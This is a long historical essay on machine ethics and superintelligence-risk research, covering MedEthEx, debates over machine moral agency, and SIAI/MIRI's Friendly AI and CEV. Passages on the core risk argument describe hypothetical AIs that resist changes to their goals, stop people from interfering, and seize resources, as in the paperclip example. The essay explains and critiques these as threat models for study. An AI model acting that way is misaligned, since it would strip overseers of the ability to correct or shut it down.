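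Allen and Wallach preferred to combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. Allen observed that people often have to act before they can work out the consequences, so they rely on habits and feelings, and afterwards use principles to judge what they did and adjust the habits. The chapter of *Moral Machines* called *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009) treats Aristotle's virtues as a model for this, because a designer can describe a virtue such as honesty in advance but an agent acquires it through practice. The hybrid approach does not specify when a principle should overrule a habit. Allen thought that duties, consequences and dispositions all matter, that none always comes first, and that engineers were a long way from building a machine that worked this way.

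### The Andersons' medical-ethics programs

The Andersons made the field's best-known attempt to extract a moral principle from cases. They adopted the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, one that people should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons wanted a procedure instead, and with colleagues they looked for one using a program called MedEthEx.

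MedEthEx covers a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Nobody may force treatment on the patient. The choice involves three duties from medical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy.

Each option receives a whole number for each duty. If a refusal will probably lead to severe harm that treatment could prevent, accepting it scores −2 for nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2. Beneficence is scored the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for example because the patient is misinformed or depressed.

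The team trained the program on four cases. The scores in each cell are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Training case | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A patient believes false rumours about a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
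| 3. A patient with incurable cancer denies being ill and refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. A depressed patient refuses safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The right answers came from the published judgements of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. MedEthEx then used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces rules made of logical conditions. It subtracted the worse option's scores from the better option's, and it reversed the pairs to get four examples of wrong answers. It started with the rule that every option is better than every other, then added conditions until the rule excluded all the wrong answers and still covered all the right ones.

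Let N, B and A stand for one option's lead over the other in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A negative number means that it is behind. Leaving out conditions that are always true, MedEthEx learned that an option is better if it meets at least one line of this list:

- A ≥ 3
- N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Under this rule, a health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a large benefit.

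Suppose a new patient refuses an injection because of an irrational fear of needles. Without the injection the patient will probably suffer severe harm, but the injection will not otherwise improve the patient's quality of life. Trying again scores +2, 0 and −1 on N, B and A, and accepting the refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. Trying again therefore leads by N = 4, B = 0 and A = −2. This satisfies "N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2", so the health worker should try again. Accepting has leads of −4, 0 and 2, which meet none of the listed conditions. If the refusal were fully autonomous, accepting would score +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and this one-point change would reverse the advice. Accepting would then lead by 3 in autonomy, which is enough by itself, and trying again would no longer meet any of the conditions.

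Only 18 cases are possible, combining three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The program found a rule from four of them that gave the accepted answer in the other 14. The rule is consistent, people can read and dispute it, and the Andersons knew of nobody who had stated it before. It also fits Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them.

But the rule MedEthEx learned depended on more than the four answers. None of the training cases involved some harm and no lost benefit. MedEthEx extended the rule to such cases because it selects rules with few conditions. A different program could have learned a rule that required both some harm and some lost benefit and still fitted all four cases.

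The need for a rule more complicated than a weighted sum came partly from the scores the designers chose. The Andersons said that they could not get the right results by giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores, and their own cases bear this out. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for the three duties. Case 3 comes out right only if 2*n* + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. Case 1 comes out right only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*n* + *b*), but then 3*a* would be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, however, suitable weights would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

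People also do the hardest work before the program starts. In half of the 18 cases, the answer follows entirely from the judgement that the patient's decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx can prompt the user with questions to help with that judgement, but it cannot examine the patient. It also cannot settle a moral controversy, since it learns only from cases on which ethicists agree, as the Andersons acknowledged. Their experiment is good evidence that a machine can find and apply a principle in a small, well-understood area of ethics, but very weak evidence about ethics in general.

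MedEthEx only gave advice. The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a system that acts on its own to remind older people to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine does, and how many hours it takes for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. EthEl uses this information to calculate scores that change as the hours pass. It reminds the patient when a reminder is justified under the principle, and notifies the doctor if the patient keeps refusing and the danger grows.

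Others have continued this work. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, presented at the CEPE conference in 2023, describes an adviser based on the same three duties but intended for a range of hospital dilemmas.

### A neural network and a Kantian machine

Marcello Guarini, another Canadian philosopher, tried to get a program to make moral judgments without giving it principles. He trained a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many numerical connections, on cases of killing and allowing to die. The descriptions included motives and consequences, and each case was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network gave plausible verdicts on cases that were not in its training set. Guarini still thought that principles were necessary, because an agent that cannot re-examine what it was first taught is safe only if that teaching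 contained no mistakes. The Andersons could print their program's rule and check it for errors, which is much harder to do with a network.

In *Machines and Moral Reasoning*, Powers considered how a computer might process Immanuel Kant's moral imperative, which tells people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could will to be a universal law. In a 2006 article, Powers suggested that a machine could turn a maxim into a universal rule, classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and check the result against the maxims it had already accepted.

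In Kant's example of a false promise, if everybody in need of money made promises they did not intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises, and making one would be pointless. A machine cannot find that contradiction by logic alone. It also needs information about how people react to broken promises, so Powers's machine needs a theory of common sense. It also needs a rule for deciding which maxim has priority when a new one contradicts an old one, because coming first is not a moral reason to keep the old one.

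### Machines of the next decade

*Moral Machines* brought this work to a wider audience. Wallach and Allen distinguished operational morality, where designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and decide its responses in advance, from functional morality, where the machine itself can detect and weigh what matters morally. They placed machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity, while MedEthEx is sensitive to a few moral considerations but does nothing without a person. Allen worried that machines were becoming more autonomous while few researchers were trying to make them more ethically sensitive.

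He wanted to concentrate on what was likely to happen "in the next decade or so". Some people who heard about artificial moral agents assumed that he meant machines with human-level intelligence, and dismissed the subject as science fiction. The Andersons met the same reaction. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson recalled that they had deliberately kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to convince sceptics. The field's short time horizon was therefore partly a way to win respect, but it also had intellectual grounds. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, was sceptical about the Singularity, and both he and the Andersons were working with machines whose abilities were very limited.

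### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Computer ethicists were meanwhile arguing about whether any machine deserves the name of moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the most influential case for it in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They argued that the question has no answer until people specify a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features they are observing. At a chosen level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

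- **Interactivity:** it and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn.

An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. The definition does not require feelings or intentions. A program that learns to sort hospital patients by urgency could qualify, because its decisions help some patients and harm others.

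Floridi and Sanders accepted the odd consequence that the same program can count as an agent at one level of description and not at another. To hospital staff who see only its decisions, the sorting program appears to adapt. To a programmer who sees all the code, it follows fixed rules, including rules for learning, so it is not adaptable and not an agent. They did not regard this as a contradiction, since the two descriptions use different levels. They also separated accountability from responsibility. A program can be accountable as the source of a harm, and people can repair, disconnect or delete it, but it does not follow that anybody should blame it.

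Deborah Johnson, who wrote the field's first major textbook, disagreed in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006). She defended a traditional account of action, in which a moral agent's behaviour comes from mental states, including an intention to act. Computers have no such intentions. Johnson thought they still matter morally, because people design them to behave in certain ways and they carry those people's purposes into situations where the people are absent. She located the moral action in the combination of designer, system and user. On her account, a biased lending program is morally important, but the moral agents are the people who made it and use it.

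Johnson's conclusion depends on her definition of an agent, and Floridi and Sanders used a different one, so in 2008 Johnson and Keith Miller shifted the argument to the effects of the definition. They thought that a level of abstraction is useful for some purposes and dangerous for others, and that one that leaves out the people behind a system is dangerous when deciding who should answer for harm. This argument is stronger than the one about mental states, because Floridi and Sanders could not answer it by showing that their definition was consistent. They could reply that holding machines accountable leaves human responsibility intact. Whether people would separate the two in practice is an empirical question, and neither side offered much evidence.

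In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know enough to predict it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

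The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias argued. A maker who cannot predict a learning machine's particular actions can still predict that it will sometimes go wrong, and can test it longer, restrict what it may learn or choose not to sell it. Part of Matthias's problem remains, because strict liability, which Nissenbaum had recommended for some software, would compensate victims without establishing that anyone deserved blame.

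### Better machines or better oversight?

Most machine ethicists tried to avoid this dispute. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach aimed to build agents that act "as if they are moral agents". The Andersons distinguished doing the right thing, which requires only a sound principle, from being responsible for it, which would require something like free will. Johnson could accept nearly all of this, since nobody claimed that EthEl deserved praise.

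The remaining disagreement was about priorities. Computer ethicists had learned from the Therac-25 that people use computers to avoid responsibility, and they wanted to know who designed a system, who profits from it and who can stop it. Machine ethicists thought that some decisions happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Wallach and Allen cited the American power blackout of 2003, when control systems shut down power plants almost before people could intervene. Allen took seriously the complaint that the word "agent" helps people give up responsibility for their technology. He answered that the phrase "artificial moral agent" sounds strange enough to make users wary. That seems optimistic, because strange phrases become familiar with use.

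A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, apparently by Danielson, falls between these positions. The reviewer agreed that power grids need fast automatic decisions but saw no such urgency in programs that collect personal data, whose owners could pay people to supervise them. A lift is like a driverless train, but it never faces a trolley problem because its shaft keeps people off the track. Engineers who leave the question of responsibility until later might also build the wrong device, because the answer can determine what they should build. Trucks were more likely than private cars to carry data recorders, since fleet owners want evidence of how their employees drive, while private motorists have little wish to record evidence against themselves.

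Machine ethics and computer ethics stayed in contact. *Ethics and Information Technology*, the computer ethicists' journal, published Allen, Smit and Wallach as well as Johnson and Matthias. Moor worked in both fields, and Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance edited *The Machine Question* (2012), the papers of a Birmingham symposium on AI and moral responsibility. The fields' daily work diverged more. A researcher who sided with Johnson had good reason to study companies, professions and laws, but little reason to write a program like MedEthEx. The Andersons' 2011 Cambridge anthology, *Machine Ethics*, reprints Johnson's paper and a version of Floridi's among its discussions of basic issues, followed by a long part on ways to build ethical machines.

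## Why did research on superintelligence risk begin outside universities?

The people who started this research originally wanted to build a superintelligent machine quickly, not study its risks, so they needed programmers and money more than colleagues in a philosophy department. The money came mainly from private donors, and most of the writing appeared on mailing lists, blogs and the institute's website. By the time Oxford gave part of the community an academic base in 2005, its members had been arguing with one another online for a decade.

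### From mailing lists to an institute

The extropians named themselves after the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to decay. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds and to live much longer. Critics later held this outlook against the whole field. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Besides Bostrom and Yudkowsky, members of the extropians' mailing list included the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Lists focused more narrowly on superintelligence followed, including Singularitarian in 1999 and SL4 in 2000.

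On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set out a programme of work for readers of these lists. He thought that AI was the best route to greater-than-human intelligence, and that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. To reach greater-than-human intelligence before that happened, he argued, people had to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time. His target date was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. Bostrom also thought superintelligence could reduce many other threats. In a 2002 passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he therefore listed it among the technologies "especially worth promoting", although it had dangers of its own.

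Yudkowsky chose a kind of organisation to suit his deadline. He ruled out a company funded by venture capital, because investors would insist on a proprietary product and "the planet will probably have fried" before the firm could start on its real project. He proposed a charity funded by grants from foundations and gifts from rich individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley. With $100,000 to $1 million, it would employ at least two full-time developers. It would need around $10 million before it hired one or two people to write articles and publish papers, and their job would be to spread the idea. The research itself would consist of designing and coding the machine. A university would have suited this project poorly, since departments reward papers and would have been unlikely to put a 20-year-old without a degree in charge.

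Yudkowsky founded SIAI that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They soon decided that a small private team could build the seed AI without the open-source volunteers and new AI industry that the plan had called for. In 2001 SIAI began developing a programming language called Flare to build it, but cancelled the language in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

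### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky sent a draft of his theory of Friendly AI to the extropians list so that people "in the community" could comment before the official launch. The finished document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was almost as long as a book and appeared on SIAI's website in June 2001. It opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur, and Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology. In it, Yudkowsky invited comments from academics as well as futurists, but he did not put it through a journal's peer review.

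A Friendly AI has to stay good for people however intelligent it becomes, so Yudkowsky excluded any method that depends on keeping the AI stupid or misinformed. Such a method would fail as soon as the AI improved.

Yudkowsky told designers of Friendly AI to plan for the worst by assuming that the machine would go from modest abilities to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would have advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody would get a chance to shut it down. This was an engineer's kind of caution. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's income might assume half the planned traffic, but a cautious engineer would design the bridge for ten times as much. Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, not just a worst case to plan for.

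He divided the design problem into three parts:

- **Content** is what the AI should decide in a particular case.
- **Acquisition** is how the AI can learn to make such decisions.
- **Structure** is how to build an AI that wants to learn them, and wants its programmers' mistakes corrected.

Yudkowsky considered structure the only part unique to Friendly AI. Programmers are almost certain to make mistakes about morality, and an AI with the right structure would help find and correct them. An AI without it might defend a mistake as one of its goals. In these terms, MedEthEx, the program that learned a principle of medical ethics from four cases, dealt with content and acquisition. It did not need structure, because it could not alter itself and had no goals for its own future.

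For content, Yudkowsky provisionally adopted "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI should not cause anybody involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil people's requests. This left most moral questions to the individuals concerned. He thought drawing up lists of prohibitions was "worse than useless" without a theory of the other two parts.

### From building AI to preventing harm

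MIRI now says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem.

Yudkowsky's recollections suggest that his view changed gradually. At sixteen he thought that a sufficiently powerful self-improving AI would turn out well without any special effort. He wrote in 2004 that he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, which would have been around the time he founded SIAI. Even then he recommended Friendly AI mainly as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) traces his change of mind to a science-fiction story he was writing about a device that forces a particular outcome. Like human intelligence and natural selection, the device steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process,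 and concluded that such a process could steer towards any outcome. Looking back at an AI he had designed in 1997, he decided that it would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he realised in late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He thought this was hard to admit among AGI researchers, who respected people with code to show. The date is uncertain. Yudkowsky warned that he did not clearly remember the order of events or even the years, and a commenter who seems to have followed the events at the time placed most of them about a year earlier.

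Yudkowsky, SIAI's founder, had probably accepted the danger by early 2003, but the institute took about another decade to make prevention its main purpose. Until 2006, its tax forms gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2004 Yudkowsky still hoped that his side would launch a superintelligence before anyone less careful did. In 2008 SIAI helped to found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Goertzel directed. SIAI's 2007 tax form had added the aim of fostering a research community, and the 2010 form mentioned developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) described SIAI's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2013 the stated purpose became ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence came last on the list of activities,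 to be done "as necessary".

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected to the new approach in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things. He also expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that worked out safety before building would be unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing that the result would be good. Legg's objection is strongest if other groups will build AGI regardless, because a theory of safety is then little use unless it applies to their machines.

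### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a fuller account of what a Friendly AI should do. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision, while giving him box B respects his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

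- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he or she is now.

A strong, clear wish shared by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent, so agreement would not mean a majority vote. The AI should also need less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake but a poor reason to fill the world with it.

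Yudkowsky preferred coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a short list of moral principles because whoever writes the list may be wrong and usually provides no way to change or abandon it. Under CEV, if better-informed people would not want the system, it should replace itself with something they would want or shut down. He regarded CEV as a starting point from which humanity could choose something else.

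The most obvious objection to CEV is that people's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. Burden et al. point out that Yudkowsky also left open how much agreement is enough. Somebody must also define "volition" before the AI can extrapolate it, and Yudkowsky conceded that different definitions might lead to different final results. CEV therefore reduces the programmers' influence over the future without removing it.

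Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "already obsolete", but he withdrew only some of the rules about how much agreement the AI would need, and he wrote that the text was still not far from the mark. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is therefore a little misleading when it reports that he considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. A later version of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal.

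The 2004 essay also helps explain why SIAI put so little effort into academic moral philosophy. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to design an AI whose goal, whatever the programmers intended, did not lead it to wipe out humanity than to choose a good goal. He called arguing about what the AI should value "easy, fun, and distracting" and compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution.

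### The core argument

Four writers supplied the main premises of the case for danger, over almost fifty years:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible (Good, 1965).
2. A machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal (Bostrom, who called this the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and to resist changes to itself (the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, 2008).
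4. Human values are hard to specify (Yudkowsky).

If all four claims are true and people build a superintelligence without first solving the problem of its goals, it is likely to have both a goal that conflicts with human survival and the power to pursue it.

Hanson, the economist from the extropians list, debated the premise of an intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in late 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later published as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools for improving tools will soon let it produce cheaply enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance, since companies already use tools to make better tools and the whole economy shares the gains. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention on the scale of the first animal or human brains, and he thought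 a self-improving AI could be one. Hanson's objection is compatible with machines eventually far surpassing people. But if they improve gradually and in many places at once, no single machine takes over, and people have more time to correct mistakes.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction and planning. A common objection to his orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Yudkowsky had assumed much the same at sixteen. This would make superintelligence safe only if moral truths exist and knowing them moves any mind to follow them. The second condition is doubtful even for people, since a skilled fraudster may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

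A better objection is that a goal can be possible without being likely. In a 2016 response to Yudkowsky on the economics website Econlib, one writer called it a "flimsy reason to worry" that AIs are not automatically nice, because no species is, including humanity. The argument works only if an AI has a substantial chance of being dangerous. The writer accepted that claim, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and found this no more frightening than the governments themselves. The orthogonality thesis was meant to rule out a reason for complacency, and it does not show which goals designers will produce.

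Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, improve itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, because each of these helps it to succeed. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and stops people from interfering because that would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the goal to one million paperclips may not help. As Burden et al. explain, the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting them again.

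These examples assume that the AI maximises something. In 2008 a commenter called Roko challenged that assumption on Yudkowsky's blog with a program that endlessly switches a tiny world back and forth between two states, A and B. No ranking of the two states explains this behaviour, because the program keeps leaving whichever state is ranked higher. Another commenter replied that the highest score could go to the whole alternating sequence instead. Roko answered that any behaviour maximises something if whole histories count, so calling an agent a maximiser would not help predict what it will do. This is a good reason not to treat the tendencies as laws that apply to every intelligent machine. It is a weaker reason to think AIs will lack them, since resources are useful to any agent with a large, long-term goal, whether or not it maximises anything. Burden et al. add that people don't obviously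 maximise anything either, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

Yudkowsky imagined programmers who train an AI to make people smile, and who find that it fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought that human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, and that an AI given ten of them perfectly would still override the rest, for instance by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. Programmers may not have to write all these values down, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous could learn what people want and would know that they did not mean tiny faces. Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI already expected the AI to learn most of its morality, but he argued that an AI might understand what people want without wanting it too. The difficulty then lies less in specifying values than in giving a machine the motive to adopt them.

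Each premise is more plausible in a weak form than in the strong form that makes disaster look almost certain. Together, the weak forms still support a serious risk because the harm would be permanent. The size of the risk depends heavily on whether people can notice and correct a bad goal in time, the question that also worried Wiener in 1960.

### Donors, summits and blogs

SIAI could begin accepting tax-deductible gifts in April 2001, as Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Its finances remained small for years. Peter Thiel gave $100,000 to match other people's donations in a fundraiser that ended in February 2006. He joined SIAI's board of advisers that month, and he and his foundation kept giving until 2015. In the winter of 2010–11, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. SIAI's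 loss of about $119,000 to theft by two former employees in 2009 was very large compared with these sums. The institute depended on people who found its ideas exciting and could decide for themselves where their money went, much as Yudkowsky had predicted in 2000.

It reached such people mostly through public events and writing. SIAI held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, and the summits became annual events in the San Francisco area and New York. Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* that November, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at great length about reasoning, morality and AI. He had told the SL4 list in 2003 that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract the "extremely bright programmers" SIAI needed. The blog posts largely took the book's place, and in February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish their own posts.

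SIAI called LessWrong a key place to recruit, and many members of its visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. According to Timelines, several of its larger donors first came across it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing in 2010. LessWrong also gave new ideas hundreds of critical readers within hours, but those readers had mostly learned the subject from the same blog posts, so they could not fully replace outside experts.

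### Inside the universities

The community was never wholly outside universities. Hanson was a professor at George Mason University. Bostrom had a research post at Oxford by 2003 and took part in the early machine ethics workshops at Baden-Baden. His Future of Humanity Institute also started with a private donor's money. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years.

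Ough writes that the new institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement, and that its researchers gave AI more attention in the early 2010s. Bostrom hired Sandberg, and later Drexler, from the extropian circle. Researchers had no teaching duties and faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic way, so they could study superintelligence risk under Oxford's name with some of the freedom of a mailing list.

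Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which included chapters by Yudkowsky, who worked outside universities, alongside work on nuclear war and asteroids. The following year, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI in the third edition of their standard textbook. In 2010 David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He broke Good's argument into separate steps and stated one of its hidden assumptions, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. A philosophy journal could publish an argument this careful, and Chalmers's reputation was secure enough for him to take the risk.

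Other academics were less welcoming. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took existential risks seriously, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. But by the time his book appeared in 2003, SIAI was three years old and had already chosen to work as a private charity. Academic scepticism may have kept the subject outside universities for longer, but it does not explain why Yudkowsky began outside them.

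### The turn to mathematics

SIAI came under pressure to show results. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director since November 2011, was already trying to make the institute more professional. That autumn SIAI held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and in December Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit.

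In January 2013 SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, and it held three more workshops by September. Participants worked on a form of the structure problem from 2001. An AI that rewrites itself needs some reason to trust the program it is about to become, but mathematical logic limits what a system can prove about itself. Researchers could work on such questions without building an AI, and mathematicians could check the researchers' proofs even if they doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming.

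## When did the communities meet, and what came of it?

Between 2002 and 2013, members of the three communities attended some of the same conferences, wrote for two of the same publications and argued about one another's work online. Usually only one or two people crossed over at a time.

### The Baden-Baden workshops, from 2002

The earliest contact came through George Lasker, who organised a conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden. In 2002 he invited Iva Smit, a consultant, to chair a workshop there on the cognitive, emotional and ethical sides of decision making in people and AI. The workshop met again in later years, and Wendell Wallach co-chaired it several times. It attracted people from all three communities. Colin Allen, Michael and Susan Anderson and the philosopher Steve Torrance became known for machine ethics, Bernard Stahl worked on computer ethics, and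 Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence.

The list of participants combines several years, so the people on it may not all have met. Bostrom and the Andersons, for example, may have come in different years.

Bostrom's paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in the workshop's proceedings. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, cites it as pages 12 to 17 of the second volume, which Smit and others edited in 2003. The proceedings therefore included six pages on superintelligence alongside papers on much less capable machines.

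The workshops led mostly to work on machine ethics. Smit, Wallach and Allen wrote a paper for the 2005 AAAI symposium, and a year later Allen and colleagues published "Why Machine Ethics?" in a magazine for AI researchers. At least one reader of Bostrom's paper, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machine ethicists to discuss superintelligence. Hibbard had published a book called *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002.

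### Hibbard's rejected paper, 2005

The Andersons chaired the 2005 symposium with Chris Armen, their co-author on early machine ethics programs, according to AAAI. Hibbard sent them a paper calling for a broad public movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, so that the machines would serve everyone's long-term happiness. He ended by hoping that the symposium's ideas would help prepare rational policies for a much noisier political debate later in the century.

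Hibbard wrote in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the organisers had rejected his paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. He blamed the rejection on poor reviewing. He also said they had rejected another paper on the practical problems intelligent machines would cause, by "a well-known writer on AI ethics" whom he did not name.

This account comes only from Hibbard. His paper is missing from the contents list of the symposium report from AAAI (2005), which fits his account but does not explain the decision. He had an obvious grievance, and at least one of his complaints was too broad. He wrote that Marcello Guarini's paper on neural networks was the only one about building ethical machines that did not rely on logic, but the organisers had also accepted Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki's proposal, which relied on statistics from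 the web.

Hibbard also complained, more plausibly, that the symposium had no serious discussion of what intelligent machines might do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work. The titles in the contents list give little reason to doubt this. By his account, the philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord discussed Bill Joy's warnings about future technology only to rebut them. Hibbard's account doesn't establish whether the reviewers rejected the paper because they disliked its subject or because they thought it was poor. AAAI symposia were not closed to people with his interests, since he and the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel had both contributed to one on human-level intelligence the year before.

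Hibbard did not represent SIAI either. His *SIAI critique* documents a long argument with the institute on the SL4 mailing list, during which SIAI asked him to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI. Afterwards he accused its supporters of contempt for the democratic process. His symposium paper continued part of this argument by replying to online critics who had said that a machine designed to value human happiness would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls, an objection very close to Yudkowsky's example of a solar system full of tiny smiling faces. So the symposium's reviewers were reading one side of a dispute among people who already took superintelligence seriously.

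### Wallach at the Singularity Summit, 2007

SIAI was more welcoming to a machine ethicist. Wallach spoke at its second Singularity Summit, held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put the audience at about 1,000, while Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason*, put it at about 600.

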